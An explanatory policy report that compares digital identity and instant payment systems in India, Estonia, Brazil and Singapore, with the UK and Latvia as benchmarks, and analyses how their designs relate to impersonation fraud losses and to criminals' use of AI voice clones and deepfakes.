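# National Digital Identity, Instant Payments and AI Impersonation Fraud

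## Four national identity and instant payment systems

A national digital identity is an official means of proving online who you are. An instant payment is a bank transfer that reaches the recipient within seconds, at any hour, and is final once sent. In a few countries nearly every adult can now use both, usually on the same phone. They can pay a street vendor, and can open an account or claim a benefit without visiting an office. The same systems can also give a criminal who impersonates someone quick access to that person's money.

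Criminals have long telephoned people while posing as a police officer, a bank clerk or a relative in trouble. Generative AI gives them voice clones, which are synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, video or sound that pass for a real person. It also lets one gang run scripted conversations with many people at once. How much this helps depends on the checks an impersonator has to get past. India, Estonia, Brazil and Singapore have linked identity to payment in different ways. The United Kingdom is a useful contrast because it has had instant payments since 2008 but has no national identity card.

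### What a digital identity does

A digital identity system has four functions. At enrolment, an authority verifies that a person is who they claim to be and either gives them a way to prove it later, such as a card, an app or a PIN, or keeps a record of their face. Sign-in shows that the same person has returned. Signing records their consent to a specific act, such as a contract or a payment, in a legally binding form. Recovery restores access after someone loses a phone, forgets a PIN or changes their number.

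Account recovery is important for fraud because whoever gets through it receives a genuine credential and then looks to every bank and ministry like the rightful owner. A user who loses their phone also loses their usual proof of identity, so the operator must check them another way. This is often a one-time code, usually sent by text message, which proves control of a phone number. It may also be a face match, which compares a new image of the face with the one on record, together with a liveness check, which separately tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

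It also helps to distinguish identifiers from credentials. An identifier, such as a tax number, identifies a person and is not secret. A credential, such as a PIN, a key on a chip or a live face, is evidence that the person is present. Impersonators exploit organisations that accept a correctly recited tax number as proof of identity.

### Instant payments and two kinds of fraud

In a typical instant payment, the payer opens an app and enters a payment alias, a label such as a phone number or tax number that stands in for an account number. The app looks up the alias and shows the recipient's name. The payer approves with a PIN or fingerprint, the payer's bank debits the account, a central system settles between the two banks, and the recipient's bank credits the money. Instant payments have no built-in equivalent of a card buyer's ability to dispute a charge weeks later, or of the few hours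 a bank used to have to stop an overnight transfer.

In authorised fraud, also called authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives the victim into making the payment. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment using the victim's credentials or account. *Brazilian Fast Payment System* (Duarte and Almeida, 2025) reports that authorised fraud accounts for 97% of fraud cases on Brazil's Pix network. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a criminal may start a transfer, and the victim, believing the caller is from the bank, may enter the PIN that releases it. The criminal made the payment, but the bank can argue that its customer approved it. Countries that classify such cases differently will publish different statistics and refund different people.

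### India: Aadhaar and UPI

Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents after taking their fingerprints, iris scans and a facial photograph. The Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) reports that about 1.34 billion people held a live number in March 2026, and that more than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services used Aadhaar to verify people's identities. UIDAI stores the numbers, names and biometrics in one place, the Central Identities Data Repository.

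In an Aadhaar check, according to UIDAI's *Operation Model*, the bank or office collects the person's Aadhaar number together with a fingerprint, a face image, a one-time code or personal details, and its app encrypts this data. A network intermediary passes the data to the repository, which compares it with the record under that number and returns a digitally signed yes or no. If the bank requests it, the repository returns the person's details instead, a service called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"). Because every request includes the number, the repository compares a face with one record and does not search the whole population for a match. To pass a face check, an impostor therefore needs a particular victim's number as well as a passable copy of that victim's face. The Press Information Bureau (2025) counted 282.9 million face checks in November 2025, up from 120.4 million in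 November 2024.

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is the instant payment network of the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). The European Payments Council's *UPI* describes its ownership and governance as industry-led, under the guidance of the Reserve Bank of India. UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, or about 824 million a day, based on figures in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it made up 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, so most UPI payments are small.

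A participating bank registers each user and links the account to a UPI ID, which works rather like an email address. A user may also take a phone number as an alias, and NPCI keeps the database that links it to the UPI ID, as PhonePe's *What is NPCI’s database?* explains. NPCI routes government benefit payments using a separate list, the mapper, which links Aadhaar numbers to banks and holds a code for each bank.

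Most users approve a payment with a UPI PIN. Since October 2025 they have also been able to use their phone's fingerprint or face sensor, and they approved 611 million payments this way in June 2026, according to IANS's *Biometric authentication-based UPI transactions cross 600 million in June* (2026). These payments averaged about 416 rupees, a third of the UPI average in November. The phone's sensor does not check Aadhaar, but on the same day that sensor approval launched, NPCI launched a separate feature that lets users set or reset their UPI PIN with an Aadhaar face check, according to The Week's *NPCI launches slew of UPI-focused products* (2025).

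In its *UPI Biometric PIN Set FAQs*, NPCI justifies the change by saying that nobody can intercept a face or fingerprint as they can a text message. NPCI is right about text messages, but the change also means that the check used for welfare and e-KYC can now be used to set a payment PIN. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, a face check and a SIM card also open the Aadhaar app, where the holder can update the mobile number on record. Other safeguards remain, including the link between a UPI app and the SIM card the bank has on file. Still, security depends more on the quality of one face check than it did two years ago.

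UIDAI has begun to move some identity checks off its central systems. In September 2026 its chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, announced software that lets banks run Aadhaar face checks on their own servers, according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026). Each bank would have to secure its own process, and a breach at a bank would not reach the central systems. The central service was by then handling about 100 million authentications of all kinds a day.

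### Estonia: two PINs and euro transfers

Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, does not use face recognition for everyday sign-in. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which is not secret, and citizens must hold an identity card from the age of 15. The card's chip contains two private keys. One PIN unlocks the key for signing in, and a second, longer PIN unlocks the key for signing documents. A signature made with the second key has the same legal force across the European Union as a handwritten one.

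Two other tools do the same job without a card reader. Mobile-ID stores the keys on a special SIM card. Smart-ID, an app from the private company SK ID Solutions, splits the key between the phone and the company's servers so that neither can sign alone. It is also available in Latvia and Lithuania. Both tools use one PIN for logging in and another for signing. Banks accept all these tools for logging in and approving transfers, so Estonians can use the same credential for the state portal and their bank account.

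The state holds the photographs and fingerprints it collects for identity documents, but signing in never uses them. A faked face is useful mainly at enrolment, because some people can set up Smart-ID remotely by matching their face to the photograph in a document's chip. Otherwise, an impersonator has to steal the card or phone and learn the PINs, or persuade the owner to enter them.

Estonia has no national instant payment network. Its banks use the euro-wide instant transfer scheme. EU law required banks in the euro area to be able to receive these ten-second transfers from January 2025 and send them from October 2025. The same law requires the payer's bank to check with the recipient's bank, before each transfer, whether the recipient's name matches the account number. Several Estonian banks also offer payment to a mobile number through a shared lookup that customers can choose to join.

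### Brazil: CPF, gov.br and Pix

The CPF is Brazil's eleven-digit taxpayer number. A 2023 law made it the general number for identifying citizens in public services, and new identity cards carry it. Brazilians sign in to those services with gov.br, a federal account with bronze, silver and gold levels. A face match against the electoral court's biometric records earns gold. A match against the driving-licence photograph or a sign-in through a participating bank earns silver. Face checks are thus widespread in Brazil, but they do not rely on a single national face database.

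Control of Pix, which the central bank launched in November 2020, is much more concentrated. According to Duarte and Almeida, the bank writes the rules, runs the settlement platform and operates both the alias database and the anti-fraud database. Any authorised institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts must join, and over 900 institutions take part. Pix carried 79.8 billion payments worth 35.3 trillion reais in 2025, about 71% of them for 100 reais or less, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). The bank counted 148 million people who sent or received a payment that December, while Duarte and Almeida gave 163.3 million, about 80% of adults, for late 2025. The two figures probably differ because the sources define a user differently.

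Pix's alias database, DICT, held more than 920 million aliases, which Pix calls keys, at the end of 2025. Each key is tied to a person and an account. Half of all keys are random strings, which contain no information about their owner; individuals' tax numbers make up 17% and phone numbers 16%. Since July 2025 banks have had to ensure that the name on a key matches the tax authority's register. Banco Central do Brasil introduced the rule because fraudsters had been changing the names on keys to make accounts look legitimate.

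Customers make Pix payments with their bank's own app and credentials. A criminal who defeats the gov.br face check may gain access to a pension record or a tax refund, but that does not give them control of the victim's bank account. Gov.br does rely partly on banks, since a bank login can raise a gov.br account to silver level.

### Singapore: Singpass and PayNow

Every citizen and permanent resident of Singapore has an identity card number, the NRIC number, and foreigners on long-term passes have a similar one. The Government Technology Agency operates Singpass, the credential that goes with the number. Singpass has more than 4.5 million users and gives them access to more than 2,000 public and private services. Users normally approve a sign-in in the Singpass app with a passcode or the phone's biometric sensor. For some riskier steps, Singpass compares the user's face with government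 records. Singpass also offers digital signing. A companion service, Myinfo, sends verified personal details to a bank with the user's consent, so that a customer can open an account without producing documents.

In June 2025, Singapore's privacy and cybersecurity regulators told organisations to stop using NRIC numbers as proof of identity. Some companies had been using the numbers as passwords, even though clerks, landlords and employers had seen them.

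The Association of Banks in Singapore launched PayNow in 2017 as an alias service on FAST, the banks' instant transfer network, which dates from 2014. A customer links a mobile or NRIC number to an account, and a payer who enters that number sees a name before confirming. Customers pay through the bank's app with the bank's credentials, as in Brazil. The separation between payments and national identity is narrowing, though. In September 2024 the banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced that customers setting up the digital token that approves transactions would have to pass a Singpass face check in higher-risk cases.

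### Three meanings of "centralised"

Admirers and critics both call such systems centralised, but they may mean different things. A country can have one identifier for everyone, one database of faces or fingerprints that services check people against, or one directory that links people to accounts, and it can have any of these without the others.

| Country | One identifier for everyone | One database of faces or fingerprints for online checks | One directory linking people to accounts |
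|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, the Aadhaar number | Yes, Aadhaar's repository | Two partial ones: phone number to UPI ID, Aadhaar number to bank |
| Estonia | Yes, the personal code | No; sign-in uses keys and PINs | Only an optional phone-number lookup |
| Brazil | Yes, the CPF | No; electoral and driving-licence records are separate | Yes, DICT |
| Singapore | Yes, the NRIC number | Yes, government face records | Yes, the PayNow register |

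A single identifier makes it easier for a criminal to combine leaked records, and a caller who can recite a victim's number, address and bank sounds official. The identifier also helps a second bank recognise the same fraudster. In Brazil, a bank can attach a fraud marking to a user as well as to a key, and every other participant can see the marking.

When many services rely on a single biometric database, a weak check can fail for all of them, and victims cannot change their faces. Centrally stored photographs can also leak. In 2021 a hacker in Estonia downloaded nearly 300,000 document photographs from a state system. The photographs were of little use for signing in because Estonian sign-in does not depend on faces, but the same leak would matter more in a country where it does. However, a single operator can refuse a person who tries to enrol twice, and can improve the check for every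 service at once.

A central operator may know less about how its system is used than one would expect. UIDAI does not collect or keep the purpose of an authentication, according to the Press Information Bureau. This protects people from having the state log their dealings, but it also means UIDAI cannot tell from its own records whether a face check was for a food ration or a new bank account. Checks run on banks' own servers could leave UIDAI with even less information, unless the banks report what they see.

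A directory of accounts can help an impersonator prepare, because someone who enters a phone number and gets back a full name can use that name to open a call. NPCI told UPI apps and banks in June 2026 to mask phone numbers, UPI IDs and account numbers, according to Business Today's *Your UPI payments could soon be more private* (2026). Brazil had a larger exposure in July 2025, when intruders obtained names, Pix keys and account details of about 11 million people through a court computer system that had access to the directory. But nearly every payment by alias passes through the directory, which makes it the natural place to stop payments to known fraudsters, and Brazil's central bank uses DICT, the Pix directory, in this way.

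The number of services that one credential opens is separate from all three. Estonia has no central face check and hardly any account directory, yet its credential reaches furthest, because the same PINs work for the state, the banks and private contracts. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the card's chip that left some 760,000 cards in doubt. The government suspended their certificates in a single night and let holders renew them online. A country with dozens of separate bank logins would not have had such a wide failure, but it also could not have repaired one so quickly.

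### Four routes from impersonation to money

An impersonator can reach money in these systems by four routes.

- The victim pays. A caller posing as an official, a bank or a relative persuades the victim to send a transfer, and no credential changes hands.
- The victim approves the criminal's request. The criminal starts a sign-in, a payment or a change of device, and the victim enters the PIN or code that completes it, believing it serves some other purpose.
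- The criminal passes the biometric check as the victim. A photograph, mask or deepfake gets through a face match and its liveness check, and the criminal then signs in, resets a PIN or takes over the account.
- Somebody opens or borrows an account to receive the funds. Such a mule account may belong to a person who lent or sold it, or may stand in a stolen or invented name.

Voice clones and scripted calls are mainly useful to fraudsters when the victim makes or approves the payment, and this kind of fraud is possible in all four countries. Faked faces matter most in India and Singapore, where a face check against government records can help to unlock payment. They matter less in Estonia, where an impersonator gains more by persuading the ID holder to type two PINs.

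The receiving account differs from the other three routes because they usually need one. Criminals can open one with a faked identity. *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes synthetic identities that can pass banks' remote customer checks. Some of its figures for the scale of the problem come from a company that sells identity checks, so the mechanism is better established than the numbers. Criminals who can't fake an identity can still rent an account from a real customer, who will pass any face check with their own face.

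## Comparing national fraud losses on a common basis

Singapore reported scam losses of S$913.1 million for 2025, India about 225 billion rupees and Estonia around €30 million. These totals cannot be compared directly because the countries differ in size and wealth and do not count the same things. A fair comparison uses the same year and the same kinds of fraud for every country, then divides losses by population, income or payments. The United Kingdom and Latvia, which borders Estonia and also uses Smart-ID, serve as points of comparison.

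### The official totals

Singapore's police count the scams that victims report to them. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, victims lost S$913.1 million in 37,308 cases that year, down from S$1,112.4 million in 51,501 cases in 2024. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports losses of S$410.6 million in 16,821 cases for the first half of 2026. These totals include money that did not move through banks, such as cryptocurrency that left victims' own wallets (S$182.2 million in 2025) and cash or gold that victims handed to couriers.

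Estonia has two totals for 2025. The state's Information System Authority (RIA) reports a loss of €29 million, three times the previous year's, in *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*. The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* counts 3,685 victims and nearly €31 million. The two bodies also disagree about which type of fraud caused the largest losses. RIA says business fraud does the most financial damage, while the banks attribute close to €11.5 million to scam calls, €6.3 million to investment fraud and only €2.7 million to fraud against businesses. RIA may have meant the loss per case, which is often very large for companies. The calculations below use the banks' total because it comes with a breakdown.

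Fraudsters in Latvia took at least €23.8 million in 2025, up from €16 million in 2024, according to State Police figures in BB.LV's *Minus 24 million euros* (2026). The police received 8,701 reports of fraud and attempted fraud, of which 3,165 involved a loss.

India's Home Ministry adds up the losses reported in complaints to a national portal and a telephone helpline. The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025) cites a minister's answer in parliament that put the 2024 loss at over 22,845 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). That is about 228 billion rupees, three times the 75 billion of 2023. The ministry's figure for 2025 was 22,495 crore, or 225 billion rupees (ThePrint, *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025*, 2026).

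These totals cover every kind of cyber fraud, whatever the payment method. *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), from India's Ministry of Finance, reports 9.8 billion rupees of fraud on UPI alone, across 1.26 million incidents in the year to March 2025. That amount is less than a twentieth of India's cyber-fraud total. Part of the gap probably comes from UPI's daily transaction limits, which push large transfers onto other bank channels.

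The United Kingdom's total needs the most trimming. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, gives losses of £1.28 billion for 2025. Of this, £594.9 million was card fraud, mostly online shopping with stolen card details, which has little to do with instant payments. Excluding cards and cheques leaves £576.4 million of authorised fraud and £104.4 million that criminals moved after breaking into someone's online, mobile or telephone banking. The sum of these, £680.8 million, is the fairest figure to compare with the other countries' totals. Authorised losses have kept rising since, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

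### Loss per resident and loss relative to income

Singapore's scam losses of S$913.1 million come to about S$150, or roughly €100, for each of its 6.1 million or so residents. Income matters as well, because richer people have more to lose. National output per head is a rough stand-in for income, and in Singapore it is about S$125,000. Dividing S$150 by S$125,000 gives S$12 of scam losses for every S$10,000 of output. This measure also needs no exchange rate, since both numbers are in the same currency.

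| Country | Residents | Output per head | Reported loss, 2025 | Loss per resident | Loss per 10,000 of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.1 million | S$125,000 | S$913.1m | S$150 | 12.0 |
| Estonia | 1.37 million | €30,000 | €31m | €23 | 7.5 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 240,000 rupees | 225bn rupees | 154 rupees | 6.4 |
| Latvia | 1.85 million | €23,000 | €23.8m | €13 | 5.6 |
| United Kingdom (transfers only) | 69.5 million | £43,500 | £680.8m | £9.80 | 2.3 |

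Populations and output are rounded, so differences of a few tenths in the last column are not meaningful. All loss figures are before any recovery.

India's position depends heavily on the measure. Its loss per resident is about €1.60, roughly one sixty-fifth of Singapore's, but relative to output it loses about half as much as Singapore and nearly as much as Estonia. Singapore has the highest losses on both measures. Because Singapore's output includes large profits that belong to foreign companies, its losses are probably a larger share of residents' own income than the table shows.

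Brazil is missing from the table because its central bank's fraud figure is a rate of reports and not a sum of money.

### Reports per 100,000 payments

Duarte and Almeida, who work on Pix at the central bank, put reported fraud at 6 to 7 cases per 100,000 Pix transactions. At that rate, the 79.8 billion Pix transactions in 2025 would have produced 4.8 to 5.6 million reports. If authorised fraud made up 97% of these, it would account for 4.6 to 5.4 million.

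The rate is not unusual for a payment system. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports fraud in about one in 10,000 payment transactions, or 10 per 100,000. India's rate looks far lower, at about 0.7 per 100,000, based on the Finance Ministry's 1.26 million incidents and the roughly 186 billion payments UPI carried in the year to March 2025. Even if every cyber-fraud complaint in India in 2025 had concerned a UPI payment, the rate would have been about 1.5 per 100,000 at most.

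The comparison does not establish that UPI is several times safer than Pix. Since October 2025, Pix users have been able to dispute payments in their banking apps, according to Banco Central do Brasil, and easier reporting produces more reports. Brazil and India may also define fraud differently, since 45% of the Brazilian cases involve a fake shop, product or service.

A fraud rate per payment also falls when people pay more often, even if they are no safer. Pix handles about 375 payments a year for every person in Brazil, many of them for a few reais at a shop or market stall. Brazil has 22 to 26 fraud reports a year for every 1,000 residents, compared with about 6 scam cases in Singapore, 3.6 authorised fraud cases in the United Kingdom and 2.7 victims in Estonia. These units differ slightly, because a British case is one defrauded account and may cover several payments, while Brazilian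 reports are counted by transaction. Counted by payment, the British figure is 7.5 per 1,000, about a third of Brazil's.

Estimating Brazil's fraud loss from its fraud rate requires the size of a typical fraud. If that were US$49, the average Pix payment between two people, the 2025 loss would be around US$250 million. At £2,323, the average British authorised fraud case, it would be more than £11 billion. The true figure could lie almost anywhere in between, so multiplying the number of reports by an average taken from ordinary payments or another country does not give a useful estimate.

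### Transfers that victims make themselves

Singapore's police found that 81.8% of the scams reported in 2025 involved what they call self-effected transfers, which amount to authorised fraud. The share was 80.8% in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% in the first half of 2025.

In the United Kingdom, authorised fraud made up 45% of losses in 2025 but only 6% of cases, because thieves used stolen card details so often. Excluding cards and cheques, it made up 87% of cases (248,070 of 285,716) and 85% of losses, which puts the United Kingdom between Singapore and Brazil.

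Estonian cases are harder to classify. The Estonian Banking Association describes callers who report a suspicious payment on the victim's account and ask the victim to confirm in their authentication tool that it should be stopped. This lets the criminals into the account, and they move the money themselves. RIA describes a non-profit organisation that lost more than €120,000 after someone there repeatedly entered both Smart-ID PINs for callers posing as a bank employee and a police officer. Under UK Finance's definitions, such a case would probably count as unauthorised fraud because the criminals made the transfers, even though the deception closely resembles the calls behind Singapore's self-effected transfers. Neither Estonian body separates authorised from unauthorised fraud.

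In Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom, roughly 80% or more of frauds succeed without the criminal getting past a sign-in check. A better face match would not have stopped those payments, but it could have made it harder for the criminal to open the account that received the money.

### Impersonation on its own

Fraud totals are too broad for measuring impersonation because they include scams that do not depend on anyone's identity. Examples are fake shops and Pokémon cards that never arrive, a growing problem in Singapore. Each country has a narrower category that is closer to impersonation fraud.

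In Singapore, government-official impersonation cost victims S$242.9 million in 2025, across 3,363 cases. In the first half of 2026 they lost S$90.8 million in 1,363 cases, an average of almost S$67,000 each. In 94% of the 2026 cases, the first caller posed as a bank, telecoms or insurance employee and then passed the victim to a supposed official, who accused them of money laundering and told them to move their money to a "safety account". Two-fifths of these victims were 65 or older.

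India's nearest equivalent is "digital arrest", in which callers posing as police officers claim the victim is under investigation and often keep them on a video call until they pay. ThePrint reports that it accounted for 6% of cases and 9% of the money lost in 2025, or about 20 billion rupees.

The Baltic states report fraud losses by channel. Scam calls in Estonia cost €11.5 million, and telephone fraud cost Latvians more than €13 million. BB.LV reports that telephone fraud made up 55% of all cases in Latvia, but its own counts (6,479 of 8,701) give 74%. The 55% matches telephone fraud's share of losses, so the article probably confused the two. Callers in both countries pose as banks, police, and electricity companies that need to replace a meter.

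UK Finance reports losses of £55.5 million to criminals posing as the police or a bank and £36.9 million to other impersonation fraud. Both figures are the lowest since 2020.

| Country | Category | Loss, 2025 | Loss per 10,000 of output | Share of the total in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Government-official impersonation | S$242.9m | 3.2 | 27% |
| Latvia | Telephone fraud | €13m | 3.1 | 55% |
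| Estonia | Scam calls | €11.5m | 2.8 | 37% |
| India | "Digital arrest" | 20bn rupees | 0.6 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | Bank, police and other impersonation | £92.4m | 0.3 | 14% |

For Brazil, the only available figures are again shares of cases. Impersonation makes up 10% of reported Pix frauds, and fake calls from a bank or payment company make up another 6%. Applying both shares to the 2025 estimate of reported frauds gives 770,000 to 890,000 reports, or about one for every 100,000 Pix payments.

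Singapore, Latvia and Estonia have almost equal impersonation losses relative to output, which their total losses gave no reason to expect. Estonia's total loss is 35% higher than Latvia's relative to output, but its loss to phone callers is slightly lower. Some of this similarity may be coincidence, because the categories differ. Singapore's category excludes emails sent to a company in the name of its supplier or chief executive, scams using a friend's hijacked WhatsApp account, and calls from people pretending to be an old friend. Adding these three would raise the impersonation loss for the first half of 2026 from S$90.8 million to about S$153 million, and its share of all scam losses from 22% to 37%.

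The British figure is about a tenth of those three, and definitions explain only part of the gap. Estonia's scam-call figure includes cases in which the criminal made the transfer, which Britain counts in another category. Adding all British online, mobile and telephone banking fraud, as if it had all begun with an impersonator's call, is certainly an overestimate, but it would raise the British figure only to 0.7, about a quarter of Estonia's.

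### Investment scams, missing reports and later revisions

Whether to count investment scams affects the ranking more than any other single choice. They made up 76% of India's reported loss in 2025, but 37% of Singapore's, 28% of Latvia's and 20% of Estonia's. In the United Kingdom they were about a third of the money lost through transfers. Without them, the loss per 10,000 of output falls to 7.6 in Singapore, 6.0 in Estonia, 4.0 in Latvia and 1.5 in both India and the United Kingdom. India, which was close to Estonia in the first table, is then level with the United Kingdom, the lowest country.

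Investment scams could arguably be left out of a study of impersonation, because the victim usually believes in the investment rather than in a false official. But some investment scams also involve impersonation. Singapore's police, for example, have seen fraudsters advertise free investment tips in the name of the National University of Singapore. The safest practice is to give the total both with and without investment scams and check whether a conclusion holds in both cases.

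Under-reporting is harder to correct because nobody knows its size. Police figures include only victims who went to the police, and bank figures only those who complained to their bank, while surveys also reach people who told neither. In Brazil, survey estimates of the number of victims are many times the number of frauds that police record, so a table that used a survey for Brazil and police reports for Estonia would mostly reflect differences in method. Romance scams show how much the reporting channel can matter. British banks recorded 6,335 of them in 2025, or 91 per million residents, while Latvian police recorded 26, or 14 per million. Latvian police say these victims often don't report the crime. British victims have a practical reason to report it, since their bank must often refund them.

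The United Kingdom can also check its banks' figures against the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), which asks people directly about authorised fraud and their experience of reporting it. The other five countries would need a survey with the same questions before anyone could adjust their totals for unreported fraud.

New reporting channels can make fraud appear to surge. India's official figures, as reported by Millennium Post, rose from 262,000 complaints worth 5.5 billion rupees in 2021 to 2.4 million worth 225 billion in 2025, about a fortyfold increase in value. But the reporting system behind the helpline only started in 2021, so some of the growth must come from people learning where to complain.

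India's case counts are also unreliable because they vary by source. The minister's answer gave 3.64 million incidents for 2024. Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 22,845 Cr To Cyber Fraud In 2024* splits the same total into 1.92 million complaints through the portal and 1.72 million through the helpline system, so a victim who used both may be counted twice. ThePrint, also using Home Ministry data, reported 2.27 million for that year. The three counts differ by almost a factor of two, but the reported losses are practically the same, so comparisons with India should use the amount lost.

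Totals also change after publication. ScamShield (2025), the Singapore government's anti-scam service, reported losses of at least S$456.4 million for the first half of 2025. A year later the police put losses for the same six months at S$500.2 million, 9.6% more, although the number of cases barely changed, from 19,665 to 19,644. Most of the increase was in investment scams, for which Fintech News Singapore had reported losses of S$145.4 million and the police later reported S$178.9 million. Victims of these scams often learn the full extent of their loss late. UK Finance warns of a similar delay in its figures, because it records a loss when the fraud is confirmed, sometimes years after the first payment.

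Singapore's losses first appeared to have fallen by 12.6% from the first half of 2024, but the revised figures put the fall at 4.3%. The police now report a 17.9% fall for the first half of 2026. If that half-year is revised upwards by the same proportion, the fall will shrink to about 10%, which would still be an improvement. The 32% fall in official impersonation would also remain a fall after a revision of that size. A country that compares its own first total with a neighbour's revised one will make its losses look several per cent too low.

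In a small country, one crime can noticeably raise the total. RIA describes a machinery manufacturer in Estonia that lost more than €1 million after callers tricked its finance chief. That was over 3% of the national loss for the year. The same share of Britain's loss would be more than £20 million.

### Single identity and exposure to fraud

Taken at face value, the impersonation table is evidence against single identity systems. Singapore, Estonia and Latvia, where one credential opens many services, lose about ten times as much to impersonators, relative to economic output, as the United Kingdom, which has no such credential. One plausible explanation is that Estonians enter the same two PINs for so many purposes that a caller's request for them may not seem strange.

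India's reported losses weaken the case that a central identity system is in itself a strong cause of fraud, although under-reporting could explain much of why they are not higher. India has Aadhaar, yet relative to output its reported loss to digital arrest is only about twice Britain's impersonation loss, and the two countries are level once investment scams are excluded.

Changes over time further weaken the link between identity systems and fraud losses. RIA's statement that losses tripled implies that Estonians lost about €7 per person in 2024, when Latvians lost nearly €9. In 2025 Estonians lost more than €20 per person and Latvians €13, although both used the same Smart-ID app. RIA attributes the surge to criminals now approaching Estonians in fluent Estonian. AI's share in this is a separate question, but the identity system had not changed. In Singapore, official-impersonation cases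 more than doubled in 2025 and then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, with Singpass in use throughout. In Britain, which had no national identity system at either date, malicious redirection, a category that includes impersonation and false invoices, fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025.

The figures also do not show that a single identity protects people, though it may do so in ways that loss totals do not measure, for instance by making it harder to open an account in an invented name. Britain's low impersonation losses could come from the checks its banks run on the recipient's name, from the refunds that give banks a reason to stop payments, from two decades of practice with online banking fraud, or from criminals who find investment scams more profitable. The six countries do not vary enough to separate these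 explanations. Britain is the only one that does not give residents a common identity number, so the effect of having no national identity cannot be distinguished from the effects of anything else peculiar to Britain. Adding more countries would help only if they counted fraud in the same way.

Evidence from within one country would be more convincing. In India, where people can set a UPI PIN using an Aadhaar face check, NPCI could publish monthly fraud figures split by how the PIN was last set. An analyst could then compare accounts reset by face with accounts reset by other means, adjusting for differences between the people who choose each method. Estonian banks could record how many scam-call losses involved a PIN that the victim entered for the caller, and how many involved a transfer that the victim made. If most involved a PIN, the priority would be to limit what the credential can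 authorise. If most were ordinary transfers, changing Smart-ID would do little, and the effort would be better spent on payment delays and warnings.

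## Estimating how much of the fraud depends on AI

The loss totals count money that impersonators took with or without AI. No police force in the six countries is known to publish a reliable figure for the share that involved AI. In July 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked how many reports of AI-made impersonation the police had received in two years. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, answered that the police do not track this, according to his ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026). He said that identifying AI-made content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which many investigations do not need and which may be inconclusive.

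### The FBI's count

The United States, which is outside the comparison, does have an official count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, began labelling AI-related complaints in its 2025 figures. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with this label.

| Type of fraud | Reported loss, 2025 | Loss with the AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
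| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Emails posing as a company's boss or supplier | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

Government impersonation is the American fraud category closest to the fake police calls in India and Singapore, but little of it is labeled as involving AI. Investment scams account for 71% of all losses with that label.

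IC3 explains that the AI label describes the tool used in a crime and is available only after someone has selected another crime type. A complaint therefore gets the label only if something about the case suggested AI. A victim who read a machine-translated message would have no reason to mention AI. The label can also be applied wrongly, since a victim may suspect AI when a person was speaking, or may have lost money to a fake scheme that promised AI-driven trading.

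The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, based on the gap between investment losses labelled as AI-related and total investment losses. That may be true, but the gap does not show it, because it would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

Sampling avoids relying on victims. The Star's *13% of phishing scams analysed likely to be AI-generated* (2024) describes an early attempt, in which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency examined phishing scams and judged about one in eight likely to be AI-made. The agency counted scams rather than losses, and most phishing messages earn nothing. A police force could do better by sampling closed cases at random, with probability proportional to the money lost, and asking examiners to sort them into "AI", "no AI" and "cannot tell". With 400 cases, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.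 Only the sampled cases would need forensic examination, which partly answers the minister's objection.

### What AI could change

AI could raise losses in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| What AI changes | How losses would rise | What investigators would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a conversation | Gangs can afford to pursue people with little money | More cases, with a smaller average loss |
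| Language | Gangs can work in languages that none of their members speak | Fluent calls starting in several small languages at about the same time |
| Likeness | A caller can sound or look like someone the victim recognises | Recordings of calls, or video files on seized devices |
| Scale | One gang can hold thousands of conversations at once | The same voice on several calls at the same moment |

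Singapore's figures for official impersonation do not fit the first row well. The average loss slipped in the first half of 2026, but the number of cases also fell, whereas cheap automated calling should have increased it.

Interviews with people who have worked inside scam operations are more direct evidence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. These compounds run romance-baiting scams, in which a false friend or lover steers the victim into a fake investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that AI was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, and routinely altered their faces on short video calls.

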